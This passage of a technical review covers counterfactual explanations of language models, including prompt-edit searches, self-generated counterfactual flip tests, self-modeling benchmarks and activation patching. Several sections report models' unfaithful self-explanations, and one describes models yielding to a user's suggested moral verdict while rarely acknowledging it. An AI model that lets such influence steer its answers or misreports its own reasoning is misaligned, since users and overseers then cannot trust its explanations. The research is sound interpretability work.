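Searching for edits can also help test attribution methods, which score each token by how much it contributed to the output. A common check is to delete or mask the highest-scoring tokens and see whether the output changes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, object that next-token predictors are rarely trained on text with gaps. They counted an edited text as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2b, over 90% of texts with mask tokens were abnormal, compared with 1% to 11% when an editor model filled the gaps. The underscores in prompt-counterfactual explanations may cause a similar problem.

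Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore use an editor. They mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and ask the editor to fill them in so that the text fits another label. If Gemma's answer stays the same, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. The fewer tokens they have to mask to change the answer, the more faithful they judge the attribution to be. The table gives the average share of tokens masked in sentences from film reviews, using one of their three editors.

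| Attribution method | Gemma trained for the task | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random tokens | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a token's vector, and erasure sets that vector to zero. These simple methods did best, while the more elaborate KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were about as good as picking tokens at random. Integrated gradients averages gradients over a series of steps between a blank input and the real one. The test used only five steps, which may have hurt the method's results. No method explained the instruction-tuned model as well as the simple methods explained the specially trained one. When the instruction-tuned model sorted news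 articles by topic, no method consistently beat random choice.

A low percentage doesn't show that the replaced tokens produced the original answer, because the new text may outweigh the rest of the input. For example, replacing "quiet" with "unbearable" in "The film was good and quiet" could change a sentiment label from positive to negative even if "good" produced the positive label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model it is trying to change.

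### Ranking concepts by their effects

Sometimes the question is about a concept and not particular words. For example, a developer may want to know whether service or noise matters more to a model that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, define the effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ as

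effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where f(X) is the model's prediction for a review X, and E is the average over reviews. The expression do(C = c) means that we set the concept to c, which is different from selecting reviews where it already is c. Restaurants with rude waiters may also have worse food, so a simple comparison of reviews would mix the two effects.

An explanation method is order-faithful if it scores one change above another exactly when the true effect of that change is larger. If better service raises the predicted rating by 1.5 stars and less noise raises it by 0.3, scores of 10 for service and 2 for noise would be order-faithful, even though neither score gives the effect in stars. Gat and colleagues consider this a minimum requirement for faithfulness. The requirement concerns average effects over many texts, so a method can meet it and still misidentify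 what caused a particular answer.

They estimate effects in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrites the review, changing the service but keeping the food and atmosphere the same. In the second, called matching, they find an existing review that differs in the concept, here service. For "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a match could be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". Matching is up to 1,000 times faster and uses texts written by people, but this match also replaces lobster with pizza. Averaging over several matches reduces the influence of such unintended differences. For both approaches, researchers must specify in advance which concepts influence which others.

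Gat and colleagues prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, whereas a method that looks only at correlations can get the order wrong because of a hidden common cause. However, the proof assumes that the approximations give the same average prediction as true counterfactuals, which a real editor may not achieve. Their main test used reviews that people had edited by hand as the reference. Across five models, the average error was 0.32 for rewrites by ChatGPT when it was given no examples, 0.52 for the best matching method and 0.66 for random matches. Using ten rewrites or matches instead of one reduced these errors to 0.29, 0.46 and 0.54.

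A later benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), reversed this ranking. It starts from a causal model, for instance of how an applicant's gender affects their education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from an applicant's facts, a template and an invented persona. To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one fact, recalculate the facts that depend on it and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and persona. Order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons that come out in the right order, was 0.74 for the best matching method but only 0.49 for rewriting by a language model, about what a random ordering would score.

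Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they are good at imitating human edits, which served as the correct answers there. Their own benchmark may similarly favor matching, because the matches come from the same generator as the correct answers. Neither result establishes which method is better for ordinary prompts, but together they show that an edit can look just like a person's and still give the wrong estimate.

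### Edits the search doesn't try

A search can only find edits that it tries. The algorithm of Goethals and colleagues hides parts of the prompt, so it would miss cases where adding a sentence also changes the behavior. It found no explanation for several headlines, including one about layoffs at Tesla for which all 10 of Llama's stories leaned right. The researchers point out that a failed search can be informative, because the model may behave this way whatever the prompt. But the search may also have failed because it reached its 60-second limit or because the right edit wasn't a deletion.

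If an editor model proposes the changes, the result depends partly on that editor. Ross and colleagues compared their trained editor with the same model before training. Both could change the label of nearly every film review, but the untrained editor changed 36% of the words, compared with 17% for the trained one. The classifier and the reviews were the same, so the difference came from the editor. An editor that tends to produce common phrases could similarly miss a rare word that would have changed the answer by itself. The editor can also be the model being explained, as in the experiments of Kalyvas and colleagues, or an investigator model like that of Karvonen and colleagues.

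The search takes many more runs when the prompt is long. With 10 runs per version, including the original, testing each word separately takes 110 runs for a 10-word prompt and about 10,000 for a 1,000-word prompt. Testing every pair of words in the longer prompt would take about 5 million more.

Luss and colleagues offer a method that takes less compute. It replaces each piece of the prompt in turn, keeps the most effective replacement, and then repeats the process with the remaining pieces. It needs at most n(n + 1)/2 runs for n pieces, or about 500,000 if each word of a 1,000-word prompt is a piece. Splitting the prompt into 100 pieces of ten words reduces the maximum to 5,050. Another version of their method uses a fixed number of runs, trying a range of edits and then concentrating on the most promising ones.

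These savings have drawbacks. If either of two cues, like the Paris address and the French signature, is enough to produce a behavior, replacing only one hardly changes the score. A step-by-step search may then replace several irrelevant words before it has removed both cues. Replacing larger pieces of the prompt makes the search faster but doesn't show which word in a piece mattered. Goethals and colleagues propose finding the important sentences first and then searching for words within them.

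*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) uses grammar to choose which parts of a prompt to remove. In "intense pain in the neck", the system removes "in" and "neck" together, because removing only one would leave the sentence ungrammatical. This reduces the number of versions to test and avoids some of the unnatural text that word-by-word masking creates.

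### Two explanations for one headline

The headline about RFK Jr. and Trump also led to right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs with Llama. The search found that masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 in 10, as did masking both "after" and "accusation". The algorithm tests single words first, so we know that masking only "after" or only "accusation" wasn't enough.

Someone who saw only the first edit might conclude that the stories leaned right because of Kennedy's name, while someone who saw only the second might attribute this to the accusation. Taken at face value, the two edits together suggest that the behavior needed "RFK" and at least one of the other two words. Users of MiCE would miss this, because Ross and colleagues report only the smallest edit when there are several. Cheng and colleagues' tool instead shows a table of many edited texts with the model's answers, and users can group the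 texts by the pieces they contain. Such a table can include edits that made no difference, which users need to tell whether a word matters alone or only in combination with others.

The evidence is weaker for the pair than for the single word, because up to 36 pairs were left to try after the single words. If 70% of the stories leaned right whichever pair was masked, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of 36 pairs would score 3 or lower. A report of several valid edits should therefore give the number of edits tried and the results of fresh runs for each edit it lists. For this headline, 100 runs with each of the eight combinations of the three words masked or unmasked would show whether the pair matters.

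## Edits that a model writes to explain its own answer

A self-generated counterfactual is a changed version of an input that a model writes to explain its own answer. Asking for one takes a single request, whereas a search over prompts can take hundreds of runs to find an edit that changes the model's output. Because the same network writes the answer and the edit, the edit could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer, but it could also draw only on general knowledge of the task.

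### The flip test

Researchers usually test such edits in three steps:

1. The model answers a question about an input, such as whether a film review is positive or negative.
2. The model writes a changed version of the input for which it would have given a different answer.
3. The researchers give the changed version to the model in a new conversation and check whether the answer flips.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) applied this test to early chat models. In their example, Llama 2 rejected a résumé for a senior programming job. They asked it for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer to yes, and it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. Llama 2 then accepted the edited résumé. They conclude that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection, but the computer science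 degree might instead have made up for another weakness, such as a lack of experience.

The edits by Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only for film reviews, and those by Falcon, another open model, did poorly on every task. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. They found that models with 2 to 8 billion parameters could write faithful counterfactuals, but that users would need to check each one.

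The last step needs a new conversation because the old one contains the request for a different answer, and the model may just be following that request. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much this matters by testing each edit in both the old conversation and a new one, for seven open models and six datasets.

The difference was largest for school math problems. In one of them, Ken fills a box with jelly beans until it weighs 2 pounds, triples the weight with brownies, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans and doubles the total with gummy worms. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, and it changed the first weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and in a new conversation the model answered 26. (A first weight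 of 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

The table shows how often the models gave the requested answer to their own revised math problems.

| Model | New conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |

In the same conversation, the models could repeat the number from the request without solving the problem. The figures in the first column are low partly because the task was hard. It required an exact number, and the researchers asked for only the final answer.

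Testing a model's edits in the conversation where it wrote them can raise or lower the measured success rate. For short film reviews, DeepSeek-R1 32B gave the intended answer to 92% of its edits in a new conversation but to only 54% in the original one. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct results from the original conversation.

### Inputs with a known boundary

Passing the flip test doesn't show whether a much smaller edit would have been enough. To find that out, Mayne and colleagues ran models on every possible input in three small tasks:

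- **Income:** does a person of a given age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels) earn more than $50,000 a year? There are 80 × 24 = 1,920 possible inputs.
- **House prices:** is a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors worth more than $1.5 million? There are 1,600 possible inputs.
- **Heart disease:** does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have heart disease? There are 1,936 possible inputs.

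The test covered Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model first classified all the inputs and then wrote an edit for each one. The test compares each model's edits with its own answers, so the classifications don't have to be right.

For each valid edit, the researchers calculated the excess distance, which is how much further the edit is from the original input than the closest valid edit. They used Gower's distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

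The researchers used two prompts. One asked only for a revised input that would have changed the answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance between the original and revised inputs. The table gives averages over the seven models, and "exact" is the share of all edits that matched a closest valid input.

| Task | Simple request: valid | Excess distance | Exact | Minimal request: valid | Excess distance | Exact |
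|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 9% | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

With the simple request, nearly all of the models' edits worked but were far too large. When the models were asked for a minimal edit, most of their edits were too small to work. Over all three tasks, the models found a closest valid input in 2.9% of cases with the simple request and 14.9% with the request for a minimal edit.

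OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had both problems. With the simple request, all its edits were valid, but their average excess distances on the three tasks were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. When it had to raise the price of a house above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. With the minimal request, the share of valid edits fell to 50%, 40% and 32%.

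The small excess distances for the minimal request don't show that the models could locate the boundary, because the average includes only valid edits, and a tiny edit can be valid only if the original input was already close to the boundary. For example, if a model always changed a person's age by one year, its answer would rarely change, but when it did, the excess distance would be zero or nearly zero. Mayne and colleagues give the same explanation.

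A clinician who asks a model what would make a patient low-risk may therefore get a true but uninformative answer, such as a description of a perfectly healthy patient. If the clinician asks for the smallest change that would make the patient low-risk, the answer will probably be false.

### Looking for the cause of the failures

A model has no fixed boundary to find if its answers depend on how the question is worded. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by rewording the income question in 50 ways and running Llama 3.3 70B on every input again. The answers changed only in a narrow region around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that originally failed also failed with all 50 wordings.

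Other aspects of the prompt might matter more. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and found that many decisions changed with the format of the data and the order of rows and columns. This doesn't undermine the comparison above, because the original and edited inputs had the same format. But an edit that is valid in one format may fail in another.

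The choice of distance measure doesn't explain the result either. With three other measures, all of Llama's edits were valid after the simple request, but only 12% to 13% were valid after the minimal request. The researchers also tried 20 versions of each request, and none produced edits that were both valid and close. Sampling at temperature 1 instead of 0 made little difference.

Gemma and Llama may have failed partly because they couldn't calculate distances reliably. When Mayne and colleagues asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, Gemma chose correctly 58% of the time and Llama 72%. But o3 was right every time and still failed to write good edits.

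The more likely cause is that the models didn't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before proposing an edit. It calculated distances correctly, but it often referred to the decision boundary of some other model that it couldn't examine, and it didn't check whether its own answer would change. The researchers then instructed it to consider at least five edits and to imagine its answer to each in a new conversation. It followed these instructions, but the share of valid edits for house prices rose only from 21% to 23%, and the average excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

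Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. They leave open whether models could learn this.

### Edits that would change any model's answer

The flip test is easy to pass when the two possible answers have obvious examples. Kalyvas and colleagues illustrate their test with the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The edited version is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." Any competent model would classify the first review as negative and the second as positive, so the flip is not evidence of self-knowledge. It also doesn't show whether "dull" or "predictable" mattered more to the original answer, because the edit replaced both.

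Such an edit reveals little, as the earlier example of the lender shows. The lender's model adds a score to five times the years of employment. Suppose we know this formula but not the total that the model requires. The model rejected our applicant, whose total is 80, and the highest possible total is 150. If the required total is a whole number that somebody can meet, it could be any of the 70 values from 81 to 150.

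| What we learn | Possible requirements left |
|---|---|
| An applicant with a total of 150 succeeds | 70 |
| An applicant with a total of 100 succeeds | 20 |
| An applicant with 100 succeeds and one with 99 fails | 1 |

The edit to 100 could have failed, so its success is informative, unlike that of the most extreme edit, which is certain to be valid.

Madsen and colleagues noted in their original paper that a model that imitates people well enough, both in classifying text and in editing it, will pass the test without using any information about itself. Running each edit on a second model as well could check for this. Edits that flip both models' answers equally often probably reflect common knowledge about the task, while edits that flip the answers of the model that wrote them more often contain something specific to that model. Kalyvas and colleagues ran each edit only on the model that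 wrote it.

The wording of their prompts also suggests that common knowledge is enough to write edits that flip a model's answer. The basic prompt refers to "the classifier" without telling the model that it is the classifier, yet the largest Qwen model wrote edits that flipped its own answers for 94% of film reviews. In another condition, the model wrote its edit in the same conversation as its original answer, so it could see that the answer was its own. Across ten models and two tasks, this raised the average flip rate only from 62% to 65%.

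Reporting the size of the edits along with the flip rate would help. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) calculates a separate flip rate for each strength s of a change:

FR(s) = number of changes of strength s that flip the answer / number of changes of strength s

The paper applies this to changes to questions and to a model's written reasoning, but it would also work for counterfactuals that a model writes itself. A model that can often flip its answer with weak edits has shown more than a model that has to rewrite the whole text.

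The average flip rate for self-generated counterfactuals also depends on how many of the test inputs were close to the model's decision boundary. Huang and Zhang (2026) found a similar effect in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which studied how eleven frontier models react when a user disputes their answer. They compared each conversation with a version that had the user's objection deleted, and found that objections had several times more effect near a model's decision boundary. They also warn that a single flip rate treats a model that corrects a mistake the same as one that abandons a correct answer.

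### Do stronger models write better edits?

Kalyvas and colleagues report that model size had the strongest influence on whether edits worked. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on an inference task, which asks whether a statement follows from a text. The rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size raised the flip rate by about 12 percentage points on average. The table shows the flip rates for film reviews with the basic prompt, where 1B means a billion parameters.

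| Family | 1B or 1.5B | 3B | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3% | 44% | 80% | – | – | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17% | 22% | 65% | 81% | 92% | 94% |

Most of the improvement came among the smaller models. Going from 8B to 70B is a little over three doublings, so the average gain per doubling would imply a rise of about 37 points, but Llama's flip rate rose by only 2 points for reviews and by 22 for the inference task.

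Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and how often its edits were valid. With the minimal request, 67% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's edits for the income task were valid, compared with 50% for both o3 and the much weaker Gemma 2 27B. o3 was clearly the best for house prices, at 40%, and the smaller DeepSeek model was the best for heart disease, at 34%.

In the main results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model had the higher share of valid edits in 12 of 18 comparisons between two models from the same family, although they write that smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often.

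Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested some of the same Qwen models as Kalyvas and colleagues on a version of the same inference data. Their flip rates hardly changed with model size, at 65% for 7B, 67% for 14B and 64% for 32B, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues' basic prompt gave 80%, 84% and 95%. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because Wang and colleagues first asked the model for the most important words and then for an edit based on them. When Kalyvas and colleagues used a similar method, their flip rates also varied less with model size, at 85%, 84% and 90%. The tasks differed too, with three possible answers in one study and only yes or no in the other.

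| Study | Tasks | Models | Closeness measured from | Effect of size or ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalyvas and colleagues | reviews, inference | 1B to 72B | the original text | strong, mostly among small models |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | decisions, sentiment, inference, math | 7B to 70B | the original text | larger models usually better |
| Wang and colleagues | reviews, inference, news topics | 7B to 72B | the original text | almost none for Qwen from 7B to 32B |
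| Mayne and colleagues | small tables | 27B to o3 | the closest valid input | no clear pattern |

Differences in model size explain part of the conflict. A model with a billion parameters may fail because it can't follow the instructions or classify the text reliably, problems that a larger model will overcome. All the models that Mayne and colleagues tested were large enough to do both.

The differences between the tasks explain more of it. A stronger model is better at predicting which reviews people would call positive, and that is usually enough to write a valid edit. In the house price task, more information about the housing market doesn't help a model predict the floor area at which its own answer will change.

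Tables may also be unusually hard for language models. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that language models did much worse than simple traditional methods on 11 tabular tasks, and that they sometimes stated decision rules that their predictions didn't follow. A model that relies on such a rule to write an edit will misjudge where its prediction changes.

Closeness also means different things in these studies. Changing "good" to "terrible" alters only one word of a review, so the edited text is close to the original even though it goes far past the boundary between positive and negative. In the income task, a small edit changes the person's age or education only slightly. The high closeness scores that Kalyvas and colleagues report are therefore compatible with the trade-off between validity and proximity in the tables. Kalyvas and colleagues say they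 don't claim to have found the smallest possible edits.

Running models of all sizes on complete tables would distinguish between these explanations. If the share of valid edits after the minimal request rose steadily from 1B to 70B, the range of models tested would be the main reason for the disagreement.

### Asking for the important words first

Kalyvas and colleagues tested whether a model writes better edits if it first identifies what its answer depended on. Their prompt asks the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. They compared the edits with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct answer. Of the three prompts, this one produced the edits that overlapped most with the marked passages in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. It also produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20.

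Its average flip rate was 63%, compared with 62% for the basic prompt and 65% for edits written in the original conversation. For the three largest Qwen models, its flip rate was lower than the basic prompt's on both tasks. The 72B model's flip rate for reviews fell from 94% to 83%.

Asking the model for a list made its edits look more like a person's reasoning but didn't make them work more often. No one rated how convincing the edits were, but a reader who judged them by whether they changed sensible words would prefer these. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that these edits reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drove the model's answer.

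Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried asking the models to identify the important words before writing their edits, and the results varied widely. The share of valid edits rose from 0% to 74% for Mistral Small on math problems, but fell from 90% to 47% for Llama 3.3 on a set of yes-or-no decisions about people.

### Models from 2026

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer ones. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on nine kinds of questions about their own behavior. For one kind, the model writes an edit that should change some feature of its answer, and the researchers run the edit to see if it does. For another, the model predicts whether a given edit will change the answer.

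The researchers separate self-knowledge from good guessing by subtracting the score of a simple rule that uses only the overall statistics. If a model's answer changes in 5% of cases, a rule that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time, so a model that also scores 95% gets no credit. They found some skill but also basic mistakes. The rankings didn't simply follow general ability, as some smaller models showed more skill than several of the strongest ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer.

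This correction doesn't help with edits that models write themselves. For tasks that require writing, Zeng and colleagues set the simple rule's score to zero, so a model gets full credit for rewriting the input into an obvious case. A fairer baseline would be the success rate of edits written by another model.

Models' mistakes in predicting how they would respond to a given edit help explain why they have difficulty writing a good one. The researchers added a short, misleading statement to a math problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answers wouldn't change, but the statement changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. A model that makes such mistakes can't reliably choose between two possible edits by predicting its response to each.

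In another example, Opus 4.7 had to write a function that finds the largest number in a list. It used an explicit loop in 2 of 5 runs, and in all 5 when the prompt also asked for helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. The model had predicted that the names would make no difference, since it could define the variables and ignore them. This reasoning was based on what the instructions required, not on how the model tends to respond to such names. With only five runs of each prompt, the change could be due to chance.

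### Training models to write better edits

If ordinary training doesn't teach models to write good edits, special training might. The difficulty is that nobody has a collection of correct explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, got around this by constructing explanations that were more likely to be faithful than the models' own. They used two versions of Tulu 2, an older model based on Llama 2, and built each example as follows:

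1. Replace each word of the input in turn with a marker that shows a word is missing, and measure how much the probability of the model's answer falls.
2. Select the word with the largest effect.
3. Ask the model for a replacement word that would make its second most likely answer the most likely one.

For "I hate waking up early", the selected word could be "hate" and the replacement "love". The researchers also used the same information to write two other styles of explanation. One names only the important word, and the other repeats the sentence with that word blanked out.

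For the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters, only 44% of the constructed edits to short social media posts flipped the answer, compared with 34% of the model's own edits. The researchers trained a separate model on each style and then tested one-word edits on new inputs. The table gives the share of valid edits before and after training on counterfactuals.

| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
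|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of posts | 17% | 24% | 30% | 60% |
| Inference | 8% | 17% | 24% | 19% |
| News topics | 9% | 25% | 5% | 42% |

Training on the correct classifications instead did not produce this improvement, so the gains came from the explanations and not just from more practice with the task.

When the prompt allowed edits of any length, the 13B model's share of valid sentiment edits still rose, from 35% to 50%, but the 7B model's fell slightly, from 25% to 23%. Training on counterfactuals for one task also did little to improve counterfactuals on another. Models that learned to name the important word got better at naming it on new tasks, with gains of 7 and 4 points for the 13B model after training on sentiment.

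The improvement carried over between styles. For instance, after learning only to name the important word in a post, the 13B model also wrote more valid counterfactuals. The two styles are quite different, since one gives a word that supports the answer and the other gives a sentence that contradicts it. Doi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may have gained a general ability to explain themselves. They also note that the words in the explanations varied with the style and the task.

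A simpler explanation is that the models learned to find the word that would matter most to any reader or classifier. The words that appeared most often in the valid counterfactuals for sentiment included "happy", "hate", "good", "bad" and "terrible", which would affect any sentiment classifier. This skill would carry over from naming a word to replacing it, and it requires no self-knowledge. Running the edits on an untrained model would help distinguish the two explanations.

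Training on counterfactuals also changed the answers that the models were explaining. The 13B model's accuracy rose from 71% to 80% on sentiment and fell from 81% to 70% on inference. Some of the new edits may therefore have worked because the model's decision boundary had moved, rather than because the model had become better at finding it.

Researchers can also train models to predict the effect of edits they are given. Karvonen and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both did this, with some success beyond the training tasks. Zeng and colleagues found that the gains didn't consistently reflect privileged access to the model's own decision process.

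## Explanations from inside the network

A mechanistic explanation makes a claim about a model's internal process, and editing the prompt can't settle whether that claim is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", a pattern of activity associated with Texas appeared in the network. When the researchers replaced it with one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

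An input counterfactual could replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", which would presumably also lead to "Sacramento". This would show that the answer depends on the city, but not whether the model works out the state first or has memorized a capital for each city. The experiment inside the network supports the idea that the model works out the state first, because changing only the state changed the answer.

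However, the mechanistic finding doesn't show what the model would do with other prompts. The model might fail to connect a misspelled "Dalas" with Texas, or it might answer "Austin" to almost any question about Dallas. We would have to run it on those prompts to find out.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation carries the information that makes the difference between two prompts. It works as follows:

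1. Run the model on the real prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on a changed prompt.
3. Run the changed prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves back toward the output for the real prompt.

The last step needs a score s for the answer. In the Dallas example, we could use the log-probability of "Austin" minus the log-probability of "Sacramento". The share of the difference that the patch restores is then

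recovery = (s_patched − s_changed) / (s_real − s_changed)

Suppose the score is 3 for the real prompt, which means "Austin" is about 20 times as probable as "Sacramento". For the prompt with "Oakland", the score is −1. When we patch the middle-layer activation from "Dallas" into the run on the "Oakland" prompt, the score rises to 2. The recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%.

This doesn't mean that 75% of the model's reasoning happens there. If we patch in the opposite direction, putting the "Oakland" activation into the "Dallas" run, the score might fall only from 3 to 2.5. The activation would then be enough to restore most of the difference, but most of the difference would also remain without it, perhaps because other positions carry the same information. The Paris address and the French signature posed the same problem for prompt edits, since either cue alone was enough.

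Patching also needs a changed prompt, and the result depends on which one we choose. If we replace "Dallas" with "Houston", the score stays near 3 because Houston is also in Texas, so there is almost no difference to recover. The activation that represents Texas looks irrelevant because it is nearly the same in both runs. If we keep "Dallas" but ask for the state's largest city instead of its capital, patching can locate where the network represents the question, but not where it represents the state. A patching result is therefore about the difference between two inputs, and a report of the result should include both inputs.

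### A suggestion that models rarely mention

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) used patching to study how a user's opinion affects a model's reasoning. The researchers gave two small open models stories about everyday moral conflicts and asked whether each story's writer was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong but were curious what the model thought. The researchers compared the answers with the judgments of an online community, and searched 500 responses from each model for mentions of the user's suggestion.

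| | Gemma 4 E4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the suggestion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the suggestion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Responses that openly acknowledge it | at least 4 of 500 | at least 113 of 500 |

The counts could be too low, because the search relied on a few keywords, such as "user" and "suggest".

Two sampled responses may differ by chance, so Im and colleagues keep one response fixed and run it through the model twice, once after each prompt. At every position in the response, they compare the next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure used to compare evil twins with ordinary prompts. Any difference must come from the suggestion.

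They then train an edit module, a small network that adds a vector to the activation at each token position in one layer near the middle of the model. Its task is to make the model behave as if the suggestion were present when it is absent, or the reverse. Its success is

recovery = 1 − L/D

where D is the average divergence between the two prompts without any edits and L is the divergence that remains with them. A recovery of 100% would mean that the module reproduced the effect of the suggestion perfectly.

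The researchers trained one version of the module to match the output probabilities and another to match the activations that the other prompt produces. For the DeepSeek model, matching outputs recovered 47.8% of the effect and matching activations recovered 20.4%. For Gemma, matching activations could even make the outputs less similar than with no edits. Yet the activation-matching version reproduced the activations more closely, so a close match to an activation can still miss the parts that later layers use.

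The module's edits can help indicate where the suggestion acts. Im and colleagues estimated how much each edit contributed, then checked the estimates by removing individual edits. Within a typical response, the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. These correlations are based on ten edits per response, half of them chosen for their high estimates. The correlation was lower across all tokens.

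Many of the most important edits were at tokens with no obvious connection to the moral question. For Gemma, a four-space indent was the most frequent token among the top 5% of edits. Words from the question itself, such as "wrong" and "author", also ranked highly for both models.

Since the edit module is added to the model, these clues might not apply to the model itself. The researchers tested them by patching the original network, replacing activations from one prompt with those from the other. For Gemma, patching only the line breaks and indents in the response recovered 11.4% of the effect. For DeepSeek, patching only the question recovered 11.3%. Patching both the question and the filler tokens recovered 16.2% for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. In all these tests, the patches recovered between 2.3 and 8.1 times as much of the effect as patching the same number of random tokens.

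Deleting the suggestion showed that it had lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Patching shows that part of this influence passes through punctuation and line breaks, where a reader would see nothing unusual. The influence also affects wording. In a story about someone who complained to flight attendants about a delay, patching at a single indent to imitate removing the suggestion made Gemma more likely to write that the attendants had treated the author "unfairly".

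Patching the question and filler tokens restored less than 20% of the effect, so most of the route is still unknown. The study also used only one suggestion and one set of stories, and a different suggestion might act through different tokens.

### Turning activations into words

Patching can show that an activation matters but not what it represents. One tool for that is the sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection:

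h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here h is the activation, the d's are the directions and most of the weights f are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few directions, but not directions that people can understand. A person or another model usually labels each direction afterward by reading the texts where it is most active. Šekrst and Geld point out that the label may describe something that only correlates with what the direction does. For example, a direction labeled "France" might respond to accented letters.

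Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about an activation, such as whether the text it comes from is in French. They learn from activations for which researchers already know the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10 percentage points. Oracles may also guess from the question. When the researchers asked one about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

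A natural language autoencoder needs neither a fixed collection of directions nor a question. It consists of two models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimize the average squared distance

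loss = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

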